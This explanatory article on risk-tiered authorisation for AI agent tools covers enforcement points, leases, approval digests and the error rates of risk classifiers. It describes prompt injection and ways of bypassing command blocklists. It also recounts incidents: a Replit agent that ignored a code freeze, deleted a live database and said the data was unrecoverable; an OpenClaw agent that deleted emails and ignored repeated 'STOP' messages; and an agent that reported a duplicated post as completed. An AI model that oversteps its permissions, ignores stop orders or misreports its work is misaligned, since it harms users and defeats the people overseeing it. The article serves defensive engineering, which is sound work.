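# Risk-tiered authorisation for AI agent tools

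## What is risk-tiered authorisation, and why not check every tool call the same way?

Risk-tiered authorisation is a method of controlling AI agents that checks an action more strictly the more harm it could do. In its three-tier form, a high-risk action waits until someone approves it. A medium-risk action runs immediately if the agent holds a recently renewed permission. A low-risk action simply runs, and someone may review the log later. The method belongs to access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource.

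A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface, so that its output can change things elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions instead of just looking things up.

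### From the model's output to its effect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as having four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the program that runs the model and passes its requests to the tools. A tool call is the agent's request for a system outside the model to read, change, send or run something. Reading is included because even a lookup that seems harmless can expose private data.

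Suppose an online shop uses agents to answer customers' messages, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model responds with a short structured text containing the name of the refund tool, an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet. The harness passes the text to the enforcement point, a component outside the model. Every tool call must go through this component, which allows, holds or refuses it.

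*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes a typical sequence from there. The software first checks that the request has the right form, then compares it with policy. It looks for specific dangers, such as sensitive data leaving the company, and applies spending and rate limits. The tool runs only after these checks, inside a restricted environment. The software then inspects the result and adds an entry, with a code for the reason, to a log that can be added to but not edited. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar process for an outgoing email. The system checks the draft against the company's data-handling rules, asks a person if the settings require it, and signs and dates a record whether or not the email is sent.

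The payment service also needs a credential as proof that the request is genuine. A credential is a piece of data, such as a secret key or a signed token, that a program presents to show its identity or rights. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, ties the credential to a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives.

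The enforcement point sits outside the model because other text can lead the model to break its instructions. An operator could write "never issue refunds above £50" into the agent's instructions, but everything else the model reads also influences it. A customer's message or a web page may contain text that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Silverlock does not consider a limit to be a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

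The position of the enforcement point also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but a call that takes another path can bypass it. It is hard to bypass a check at the payment service, but that check often has only the credential to evaluate. They recommend layering checks at several positions.

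### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether a particular action may go ahead. People often confuse the two, and with agents this is harmful because an agent that is doing the wrong thing usually still has valid credentials.

Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only, and the payment system receives a valid credential and pays. Authentication worked at every step, but nothing checked whether a request to summarise invoices included the authority to pay one.

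Two old principles of computer security apply here. Least privilege means giving each agent only the authority its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every access when it happens, instead of once at the start.

A system can easily lose complete mediation by accident. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a grading script that directly contacts Canvas, a university's course software. The script's request is not a tool call, so the harness's permission rules never apply to it. A tiered scheme can still satisfy complete mediation, because every call passes through the enforcement point and only the strictness of the check varies.

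### The cost of one rule for every call

Suppose that the invented shop's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, in these proportions:

| Risk tier | What the calls do | Calls a day | Human review at 30 seconds a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read order status, stock and delivery dates | 90,300 | 752.5 hours |
| Medium | Change an order, such as its delivery address | 9,600 (400 an hour) | 80 hours |
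| High | Issue refunds or delete records in bulk | 100 | 50 minutes |

Reviewing every call would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. It would also delay answers to customers. If an answer needs ten lookups, one after another, and each waits 30 seconds for a reviewer, the answer arrives five minutes later. Reviewing only the high-risk calls, but more thoroughly at two minutes each, would take 200 minutes a day, less than half of one person's working day.

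Hiring 104 reviewers might not make the agent safer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and Silverlock expects "reflexive clicking". Both describe approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests multiply. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, rejects universal approval because it would make the agent unusable. These are engineers' judgements rather than measurements, though the shop's numbers make them easy to believe.

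Automatic checks, by contrast, take very little time. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) measured a cryptographic permission check on agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The check added about 6.5 milliseconds to a tool call, while the model took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds. The shop can therefore verify the permission behind all 100,000 calls, and it should. But an automatic rule can only check what someone wrote into it beforehand. It can establish that this agent may issue refunds of up to £50, but not whether the lamp really arrived broken. For a large enough refund, the shop will want a person to check that.

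If the shop checks nothing, one customer message with a hidden instruction could be enough to make an agent copy the customer table to an outside address. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and an open path to the internet can do this before monitoring designed for human speeds reacts. The shop could use the log to find out what happened, but not to undo the leak.

Tool calls can also cause harm without an attacker. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for giving agents access to business software, lists ordinary retries among the risks. An agent that gets no response from the payment service may retry a refund that has already gone through, and the customer is refunded twice.

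Running without approval is also a common default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source hosts, the programs in which agents run. In 74.9% of the pairs, the default settings enforced no approval before the tool ran. Among the 25 hosts that are applications, the share was 60.7%. These figures count possible combinations and don't measure how often people run agents that way. Anthropic's research on actual use, as reported by the software vendor Cosmic, is more reassuring. It found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions are that rare, a business can review them carefully, which is a good argument for grading calls by risk.

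### What the three tiers trade

For high-risk calls the scheme uses synchronous approval: the call does not run until a person or an automated reviewer has approved it.

Medium-risk calls require a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless the operator's system renews it. The system renews the lease by sending a heartbeat at regular intervals, a signed message showing that the agent is still authorised. The enforcement point stores the latest heartbeat, so it does not need to ask a central server about each call. If the heartbeat is too old, the enforcement point fails closed, meaning it refuses the call.

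Low-risk calls get a periodic audit, a review of the log, in full or by sample, after the calls have run.

How well each arrangement suits a given call depends on three quantities. Latency is the delay the check adds. The revocation window is the longest time an agent can keep making accepted calls after someone withdraws its permission. Oversight effort is the work, mostly human, that the checking requires.

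Synchronous approval adds delay and has a high oversight cost. Its strength is a short revocation window, because a reviewer who knows that the agent has lost its permission can refuse the next call. An audit adds no delay, and the operator can choose how much to spend on it, but it doesn't stop any calls. Any revocation window in that tier therefore depends on the agent's ordinary credentials. Deochake gives a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access.

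The lease seems to offer the best trade-off of the three. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, as Deochake recommends, the window shrinks to about 40 seconds, the delay stays in milliseconds and nobody has to approve anything. But a lease shows only that the agent's authority still stands, not that an individual call is sound. An agent with a fresh lease can still send a hundred parcels to the wrong address. That risk is tolerable where the shop can correct the mistake, which is why refunds and bulk deletions are kept out of the middle tier.

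### Agreement on grading, disagreement on the middle

The three-tier scheme with a lease in the middle tier is best understood as a combination of existing parts. No single paper founded risk-tiered authorisation. Surapani and colleagues trace it to risk-adaptive access control, an earlier approach that adjusts authorisation to estimated risk, and say that none of the underlying principles is new. Deochake supplies a heartbeat mechanism but does not sort calls by risk.

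Published schemes largely agree that routine reads should go ahead and that dangerous actions should be blocked or wait for a person's approval. SemaClaw has only two tiers. The agent's internal tools run freely, while anything that reaches beyond its own environment needs consent each time by default.

The schemes with a middle tier differ in how they handle it. AWS's guidance on critical decisions asks for one human reviewer even for low-risk changes, but AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets medium-risk actions proceed and only keeps the operator informed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also relies on notification, but gives the user a short period, for example 30 seconds, to cancel. Surapani and colleagues propose that the server receiving the call check both the agent and the user behind it. Zhu and colleagues' protocol turns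 a change into a draft for a person to review, unless the operator has switched on automatic execution, preferably for a limited time. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses the middle tier for calls whose risk is unclear, rather than calls with moderate potential harm, and sends them to the user or to closer inspection.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book by an architect at IBM France, describes the closest match to a lease. In its model, low- and moderate-risk actions get a short-lived signed envelope that the enforcement point can check locally. High-risk actions require synchronous authorisation, plus human validation if they are irreversible. The book reports no measurements.

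These differences greatly affect the shop's wage bill. Having one person review each change to an order takes 80 hours of work a day, or ten full-time staff. With notifications, a new one appears every nine seconds on average, and about three changes can still be cancelled at any moment. If the operator takes a half-hour lunch break, 200 changes go through unseen. A lease removes nearly all of that labour, but an agent making bad changes will keep making them, at up to 400 an hour, until somebody notices and withdraws its permission.

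## How is a tool call assigned to a risk tier?

The invented shop sorted its calls by tool, so every refund went into the high tier. This is a reasonable start, but a tier should reflect the harm that a particular call could do, and two calls to the same tool can differ enormously in that respect. Five criteria cover most of what published schemes consider:

| Criterion | Lower-risk call | Higher-risk call |
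|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Add a note to an order | Delete orders that have no backup |
| People or records affected | Read one customer's order | Export the whole customer table |
| Sensitivity of the data | Read stock levels | Read home addresses |
| Money moved | Refund £5 | Refund £5,000 |
| Effect outside the organisation | Save a draft reply | Send the reply |

In *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, Ou (2026) considers reversibility the most useful basis for sorting tool calls. In his scheme, reads run freely, and edits that a team can roll back only need a log entry. Emails and support tickets, which a sender can partly correct afterwards, go to a reviewer in batches. Deletions, money transfers and changes to a live service wait for a person's approval. Ou cites an experiment in which asking for confirmation just before irreversible steps cut task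 completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming every step or only the end result. The experiment supports using reversibility to save users' time, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents harm.

Whether a tool call can be reversed depends on where and when it takes effect. A team can restore a file deleted from a git repository, which keeps earlier versions, but not one deleted from cloud storage without versioning. A shop can correct a delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so an address change may belong in the medium tier hours before dispatch and in the high tier ten minutes before.

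For reads, the number of records and the sensitivity of the data matter more than reversibility. Reading the customer table makes no change that could be reversed, but nobody can take back the addresses once they have reached an outsider.

The operator also has to decide how to combine the criteria. One option is to base the tier on the worst rating under any criterion. AWS takes this approach in its guidance on tiered oversight, which requires approval for any action that is high-risk or irreversible. Applied literally, this rule would require approval even for a £5 refund, because the shop can't easily get the money back. A shop may reasonably treat a loss it can absorb as reversible, but it should decide this openly and set a maximum amount.

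### Why the arguments count

A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, such as the order number and amount of a refund. A £5 refund and a £5,000 refund use the same tool, so a label on the tool puts both in the same tier. If the label is "high", a reviewer has to approve the £5 refund as carefully as the £5,000 one. If the label is "medium", the £5,000 refund needs only a fresh lease.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the same problem in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. An agent's tool may set how many copies of a service are running. Going from two copies to three adds capacity, while going to zero switches the service off. The ordinary role-based permissions in Kubernetes can allow or forbid scaling, but they can't allow scaling while forbidding zero copies.

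Podala Narasimha therefore puts a gateway in front of the tools. For each call, the gateway sends the names of the agent, user and tool, and the call's arguments, to a program that evaluates written rules. A second rule inside Kubernetes rejects the value zero, in case an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential.

The shop could write a similar rule for refunds. Refunds of up to £50 would run on a lease, and larger ones would wait for approval. The enforcement point would refuse any refund above the price of the order. It has to look up the price itself, because an agent following an attacker's instructions could supply a false one. It also needs a limit on the total refunded, since a hundred refunds of £50 cost as much as one of £5,000. If 80 of the 100 high-risk calls a day were small refunds, the reviewers' daily work would fall from 200 minutes to 40.

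An amount is easy to check because it is a single number. A shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, is harder to check because it is more like a small program and can be written in many ways. Ou reports that users of the code editor Cursor could bypass its list of forbidden commands in four ways, including encoding the command or placing it in a script. Cursor later abandoned the list. The shop can largely avoid this problem by giving its agents narrow tools. A tool that looks up one order by its number leaves much less to check than one that runs any database query.

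### Four published schemes

OpenPort, the protocol by Zhu and colleagues, sorts tools into three risk tiers. Low-risk tools typically read data or do something trivially reversible. Medium-risk tools write data, but the operator expects the change to be reversible or limited in extent. High-risk tools include destructive writes, bulk exports and other actions that could affect a lot at once. The scheme correctly treats bulk exports as high-risk even though they only read data, because a tool can do harm without writing anything.

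OpenPort stores each tool's tier in the tool's record on the server. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a tool that permanently deletes a transaction, with its risk set to "high" and a flag that requires confirmation. Since each tool has one tier, the shop would have to offer separate tools for small and large refunds, or add a policy rule about the amount. The protocol supports such rules and can also summarise a write's likely impact before the write runs.

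AWS sorts actions into three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve) based on their impact and reversibility. The autonomous tier is only for actions that are both low-risk and reversible. AWS gives no thresholds for these criteria, so each business must decide what counts as a medium impact. AWS recommends writing the classification in Cedar, a language for access rules, so that a gateway enforces it before the agent can act.

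Podala Narasimha sorts tools into observe, propose and act. He then varies the check according to whether the agent is working on a development system, a staging system for final tests, or the live production system. Deletions have a row of their own:

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the draft |
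| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refused |

The propose tier can lower the risk of a call as well as measure it. For each tool that makes a change, Podala Narasimha wants a second tool that only drafts the change. The agent can then do most of its work without waiting, and the person who reviews the draft decides whether the change takes effect. Podala Narasimha doesn't report how many attacks this stops or how much delay it adds.

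*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) uses five tiers, in ascending order: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. These describe what a tool can do. A developer can assign them quickly, but they are a rough guide to harm. A tool that reads stock levels and one that reads the whole customer table would both be read-only. SafeHarness partly makes up for this with a separate rule-based score between 0 and 1, which takes account of the tool's name, its arguments and the files it would touch. Dropping a database scores 0.95. The software approves calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a second language model, which also sees the agent's recent reasoning.

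Podala Narasimha's observe tier has the same weakness with sensitive reads. He deals with it elsewhere in the design by removing personal data and passwords from tool results and blocking most outgoing network connections. An operator who copies the tiers without these protections would leave the customer table in the least protected tier.

### Turning the criteria into a score

Some schemes calculate a number first and then divide the scale into tiers. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, assess an action along several dimensions, such as privacy or reversibility. Each dimension has a weight *u* and a risk *r* between 0 and 1. If a dimension applies in several contexts, *r* is a weighted average of its scores in those contexts. The raw score, which they call gamma, is the weighted sum:

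γ = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ

Dividing by the total weight puts it on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised score = 100 × γ ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

In the sample thresholds, the system automatically approves actions with a risk score below 30. If the score is at least 30 but below 60, it applies a safeguard that suits the risk, such as asking the user to confirm. It passes actions that score 60 or higher to a person.

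The shop could use its five criteria as dimensions. The scores below are invented, with one context for each dimension:

| Dimension | £5 refund | £5,000 refund | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Money moved | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3 |
| People affected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Effect outside the organisation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

For the £5,000 refund, the weighted sum is 2.4 + 3.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 6.3. The weights add up to 9, so the normalised score is 70 and the tool call goes to a person for review. The £5 refund has a weighted sum of 3.3 and a score of 37, which puts it in the medium tier.

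The result depends heavily on the weights. If all five dimensions count equally, the £5,000 refund scores only 54 and no longer goes to a person for approval, because the low scores for people affected and data sensitivity offset the large sum. This is a serious drawback of averaging, since a call that is risky in one respect doesn't become safer by being harmless in others.

As a partial remedy, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 100. With equal weights, the £5,000 refund comes to 69, which suggests that a few dimensions account for most of the risk and deserve a closer look. Their framework also accepts fixed rules that override the score. The shop would be wise to use one to send every refund above a certain amount to a person.

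In their example, a web agent is about to submit a user's personal details to open an account. The action scores 0.58, or 58 out of 100, with consent as the most worrying dimension at 0.80. The agent pauses, asks the user which email address to use and verifies the user's identity. Two more points would have sent the action to a person. The score's precision is misleading if the inputs are rough, and in AURA a language model can choose the dimensions and supply the scores. Satta Chiris and Mishra warn that language models can respond differently to statements with the same meaning. They report no error rates for the framework.

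### Risk-adaptive access control

Numerical scoring of this kind is older than AI agents. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a paper from IBM and the US Department of Defense, wanted to help intelligence organisations share information more quickly. Their rigid access rules refused requests that staff legitimately needed, which led to improvised exceptions that nobody counted. Cheng and colleagues proposed to estimate the risk of each access instead:

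quantified risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

Two boundaries divide the risk scale. The system allows access below the soft boundary and refuses it above the hard boundary. Between them, it allows access with extra measures, such as auditing more closely, running the program in an isolated environment or counting the risk against the user's personal risk budget. The organisation can move both boundaries as its needs change. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that accepts more risk during a market crisis, when withholding information from its traders could be costly.

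To estimate the probability that a reader will disclose a document, they combine two others. P₁ is the probability that the reader gives in to temptation, and P₂ relates to accidental disclosure:

P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

P₁ comes from a temptation index, which rises with the document's sensitivity level *o* and falls with the reader's clearance level *s*:

temptation index = a^(o − s) ÷ (m − o)

Here *a* is greater than 1, and *m* is above the highest sensitivity level that the system handles. The index grows without limit as *o* approaches *m*, because Cheng and colleagues thought that machines should not make decisions about such sensitive documents. An S-shaped curve then converts the index into a probability. P₂ is the chance of a slip of the tongue, minus whatever chance of one the organisation is willing to accept given how much the reader needs the information.

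Suppose that P₁ is 0.2, P₂ is 0.1 and a leak would cost £100,000. The combined probability is 0.28 and the risk is £28,000. If the soft boundary is £10,000 and the hard boundary is £50,000, the risk falls between them, so the reader gets access under extra measures. In the budget system that Cheng and colleagues propose, the £18,000 above the soft boundary counts against the reader's line of risk credit. The sum of all credit lines caps the risk the organisation takes on through exceptions.

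The model resembles tiered authorisation, but it refuses requests above the hard boundary, whereas a high-risk tool call waits for approval. Its formulas cover only reading information, and the flexible middle band was for people. In the IBM system where Cheng and colleagues applied the model, ordinary programs had to follow stricter rules and could never read above their level. The 2007 paper did not extend this flexibility to AI agents.

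Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access rule is a guess about the future. Multiplying probability by damage at least keeps a large possible loss large, whereas averaging would dilute it. A later paper, *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, warns that fuzzy inference, which reasons with degrees of membership instead of a plain yes or no, may be a slow way to estimate risk. It also notes that a malicious user may do damage before the extra measures take effect.

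### Who should set the label

The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server (the program that offers the tools) attach four annotations to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. A client (the program on the agent's side) can use these annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, although they are not guaranteed to be reliable as risk labels.

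The protocol calls these annotations hints. Model Context Protocol's specification *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's programming reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. This is because a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) points out.

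Even an honest description of a tool cannot determine a call's risk tier. The tool's hints do not vary with the arguments, so they are the same for a £5 refund and a £5,000 refund. The tool's developer also doesn't know whether a customer's storage keeps old versions, or how large a loss the customer can bear. Whether some annotations should be able to change between calls is an open question, according to the Model Context Protocol group that works on them.

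The organisation that runs the system the tool will act on should assign the risk label, because it knows its own backups, data and finances and is responsible for any damage. It should store the label at the enforcement point or on its own server, where the agent can't edit it. The tool's annotation can still serve as a first suggestion. If the same company runs both the server and the client, the annotation may be reliable enough to use in a rule.

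The organisation must also detect when a tool changes after it is labelled. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each tool's description and isolates the server if the hash no longer matches. SafeHarness uses a cryptographic signature for the same purpose. Both methods detect changes to the description after registration, but they do not check whether the description was true or whether the program behind it still works the same way.

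A tool without a label should not run until someone has assessed it. Under the Model Context Protocol's defaults, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can write, destroy data and reach outside systems, although according to the blog post, clients vary in how strictly they follow this. Zhu and colleagues go further and refuse every request that the server's rules do not explicitly allow. Tools that an agent has no permission to use don't appear in its list.

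Podala Narasimha's sample rules show the value of refusing calls by default. His table allows an agent to restart a service on a development system automatically, but the rules cover only restarts in production, so they would refuse the restart in development. That inconveniences a developer but exposes nothing. If the rules allowed calls by default, a similar gap could let a dangerous call through.

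*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a program that checks agents' actions before they run, has the opposite default. It allows an action if no rule matches and nothing looks suspicious, unless the operator changes the setting. This makes some sense for a programming assistant, which issues many harmless commands that no one could list in advance. The shop's agents use a short list of tools, so refusing unknown calls causes the shop very little trouble.

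### When the tier depends on the session

The risk of a call also depends on what else the agent can do and what it has already read. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of an email search tool, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. The danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A prompt injection can then make the agent leak private data, as researchers have demonstrated with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool for running code.

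One response is to raise the tier of later calls once the agent has read untrusted content, so that any call that can send data out needs approval. At the shop, however, every customer message is untrusted content, so nearly every session would start with the higher tiers in force, and all replies to customers would have to wait for approval. It would be more practical to limit the private data an agent can read, for example to the orders of the customer it is answering.

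SafeHarness changes the permitted tiers when it detects an attack. Normally the agent can use all five tiers. After one detection, SafeHarness disables the destructive tools and, if it has confirmed an injected instruction, restores the last saved state. Further detections disable network tools, then execute tools, until the agent can only read. After a set number of safe steps (five, for example), SafeHarness restores one tier. This limits the effect of a single false alarm, but an attacker might regain a tier by having the agent make five harmless lookups.

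Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks with simulated tools, both with and without attacks. For a simple agent running on DeepSeek-Chat, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7%. Adding only a safety policy to the agent's instructions, without any tiers, lowered the rate to 40.7%, nearly half of the full reduction. The system also uses input filters and a second model that checks actions, so the 28.7% doesn't isolate the effect of the changing tiers. In a design with two cooperating agents, the share of tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

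### How often classifiers are wrong

AgentTrust provides some of the few measured error rates. Yang wrote 300 test scenarios, such as deleting a folder that the agent can easily rebuild or deleting the whole file system, and gave each a risk level, from none to critical, and a correct verdict. AgentTrust's 170 fixed rules chose the right level in 73.7% of cases and the right verdict in 95.0%. Many of the wrong levels did not change the verdict, because high and critical actions are usually both blocked. This is an argument for having few tiers, since separating two tiers that get the same check adds errors without any benefit.

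The verdicts can be wrong in two directions. Yang compared his rules with other methods on the same scenarios:

| Method | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, as judge | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| AgentTrust's rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 96.2% |

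The short list misses most dangers, while NeMo Guardrails, a tool designed for chatbots, flags almost everything as dangerous. Adding the language model to AgentTrust reduced missed dangers from seven to one, out of 129, but raised false alarms from three to 12, out of 133. It also increased the time per action from about two milliseconds to about 1.5 seconds.

On a second set of 630 scenarios, the rules let through 6.4% of dangerous actions, compared with 15.7% without the component that decodes disguised commands. These results are probably too favourable, because Yang labelled the first set himself and added rules when he found gaps using the second. The rates could well be higher for commands he has never seen.

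Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most calls are harmless. If the shop ran its 90,300 daily lookups through a classifier that wrongly flagged 2.3% of them, it would get about 2,080 false alarms a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 17 hours. At 9.0%, there would be about 8,130 false alarms and 68 hours of checking. Yang's figures include warnings that don't stop the action, so the actual workload could be smaller. A classifier that missed 5.4% of the shop's 100 high-risk calls would also let about five through each day.

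The shop can avoid most of these errors because it knows its tools. It can assign lookups and refunds to tiers without guessing, using a fixed list of tools with limits on the amounts and the number of records. A classifier is more useful for agents that write their own shell commands or database queries, where no list could cover every case.

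## What happens when a high-risk call waits for approval?

When a tool call falls into the high-risk tier, the enforcement point holds it and sends someone an approval request. The approver sees what the call would do. If they agree, the system issues an approval that covers only this call, works once and soon expires. The enforcement point then checks that nothing relevant has changed before letting the call run.

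All of this happens in software outside the model. Two incidents show why telling the agent to ask before it acts, though simpler, isn't enough.

### Telling the agent to ask first

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and wrote that nobody could recover the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it himself.

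When questioned, the agent said it had panicked over empty query results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the damage was clearly possible because the development and live versions of the app shared one database and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit has since given each version its own database. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now use the development database and read live data through a read-only copy. This protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

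In the second incident, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm Yue sent four messages from her phone, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on and she had to run to the computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

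Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot targeted only emails from before 15 February that were not on a list to keep. Goldman also reports that the same workflow had run without trouble for weeks in a test inbox. That success was misleading because the test inbox was smaller and had not triggered compaction.

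In both cases, the requirement to ask existed only as text for the model to follow. Lemkin's agent didn't follow it, and Yue's agent lost it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, points out that the freeze in the Replit case was only an instruction, while the agent had working credentials. An enforcement point would have held the deletion for approval in both cases.

### One refund, step by step

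Suppose a hotel buys 100 lamps from the invented shop for £5,000 and reports that they all arrived broken. The agent requests a full refund, which is above the shop's £50 limit for refunds without approval.

| Step | What the shop's system does | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept the call | Holds the refund at the enforcement point | The payment service pays before anyone has looked |
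| 2. Fix the arguments | Stores the order number, amount and destination card | The agent changes the amount after approval |
| 3. Compute a digest | Derives a short code from the stored call | The system can't tell which exact call the manager approved |
| 4. Show the effect | Shows the manager the stored details | The manager approves a summary that leaves something out |
| 5. Authenticate the approver | Has the manager sign in on her own phone | The agent or an outsider approves the refund |
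| 6. Issue the approval | Ties it to the digest, for one use within 15 minutes | Someone reuses the approval for another refund |
| 7. Check again | Compares the order with what the manager saw | A colleague has already refunded the hotel |
| 8. Record the result | Stores the refund's reference and looks it up at the payment service | The shop has only the agent's word for what happened |

The digest is a hash of the call. If the amount changes from £5,000 to £5,001, the digest changes too. Zhu and colleagues compute it from the tool *t*, its arguments *x* and the server's summary of the likely impact, *I*:

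h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

*C* puts the data into a standard form, so the same call always gives the same digest, whatever order its fields arrive in. *H* is the hash function. Including the impact helps with calls such as "delete all duplicate orders". If that call would have deleted four orders when the manager approved it but would now delete 400, the digest no longer matches.

The agent shouldn't write out the call again after approval, because a language model may word it differently the second time. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, the server can keep the original call and give the agent a short-lived reference to it.

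The enforcement point should also build the approval screen from the stored arguments instead of the agent's description. UT Austin recommends showing the targets, values, timing and preconditions. AWS adds the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences.

The agent must not be able to approve its own request. In one AWS design, the reviewer signs in to a separate approval application, which holds the credentials that release a waiting call. For destructive actions, UT Austin asks for two people or an emergency procedure.

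In UT Austin's sample code, an approval contains the digest, the approver's identity, the times of issue and expiry, and a nonce, which is a random number used only once. Before the call runs, the system checks the time, compares the digests and marks the nonce as used, so a second attempt with the same approval fails.

Zhou and Zhang's survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SUDP, a system in which a custodian program holds the payment credential instead of the agent. The custodian checks the user's approval and carries out the approved operation itself.

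If a colleague refunds the hotel by phone while the request is waiting, the server cannot detect this from the digest of the call or the nonce. Zhu and colleagues' protocol therefore includes an optional second digest, computed from the relevant state of the order. The server recomputes this digest just before the call runs and refuses the call if the digest has changed. The agent must then prepare a new request and obtain a new approval.

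### A retry that pays twice

Retries can also double an approved refund. If the payment service's reply is lost, the agent gets only a timeout and can't tell whether the refund went through. Retrying could pay the hotel £10,000, and giving up could leave it unpaid.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes this problem and gives idempotency keys as a common solution. An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't pay again. In Zhu and colleagues' protocol, each combination of application and key can have only one outcome.

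A single-use approval stops the enforcement point from sending the refund twice under that approval, but a manager who sees a failed refund may well approve another. The shop should therefore use one idempotency key for every attempt at this refund, including attempts under a new approval.

Checking whether a call went through before retrying it is also unreliable. In a test from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed recent posts before retrying, but the first post went through late and the announcement appeared twice. The agent reported the task as completed. In another test, the same model used an idempotency key for a post on Mastodon, and retrying without checking was safe.

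The enforcement point should create and attach the key, because some models choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout in simulated software tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the other key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called the other key a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, made the right choice every time.

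### Checking at the moment of commitment

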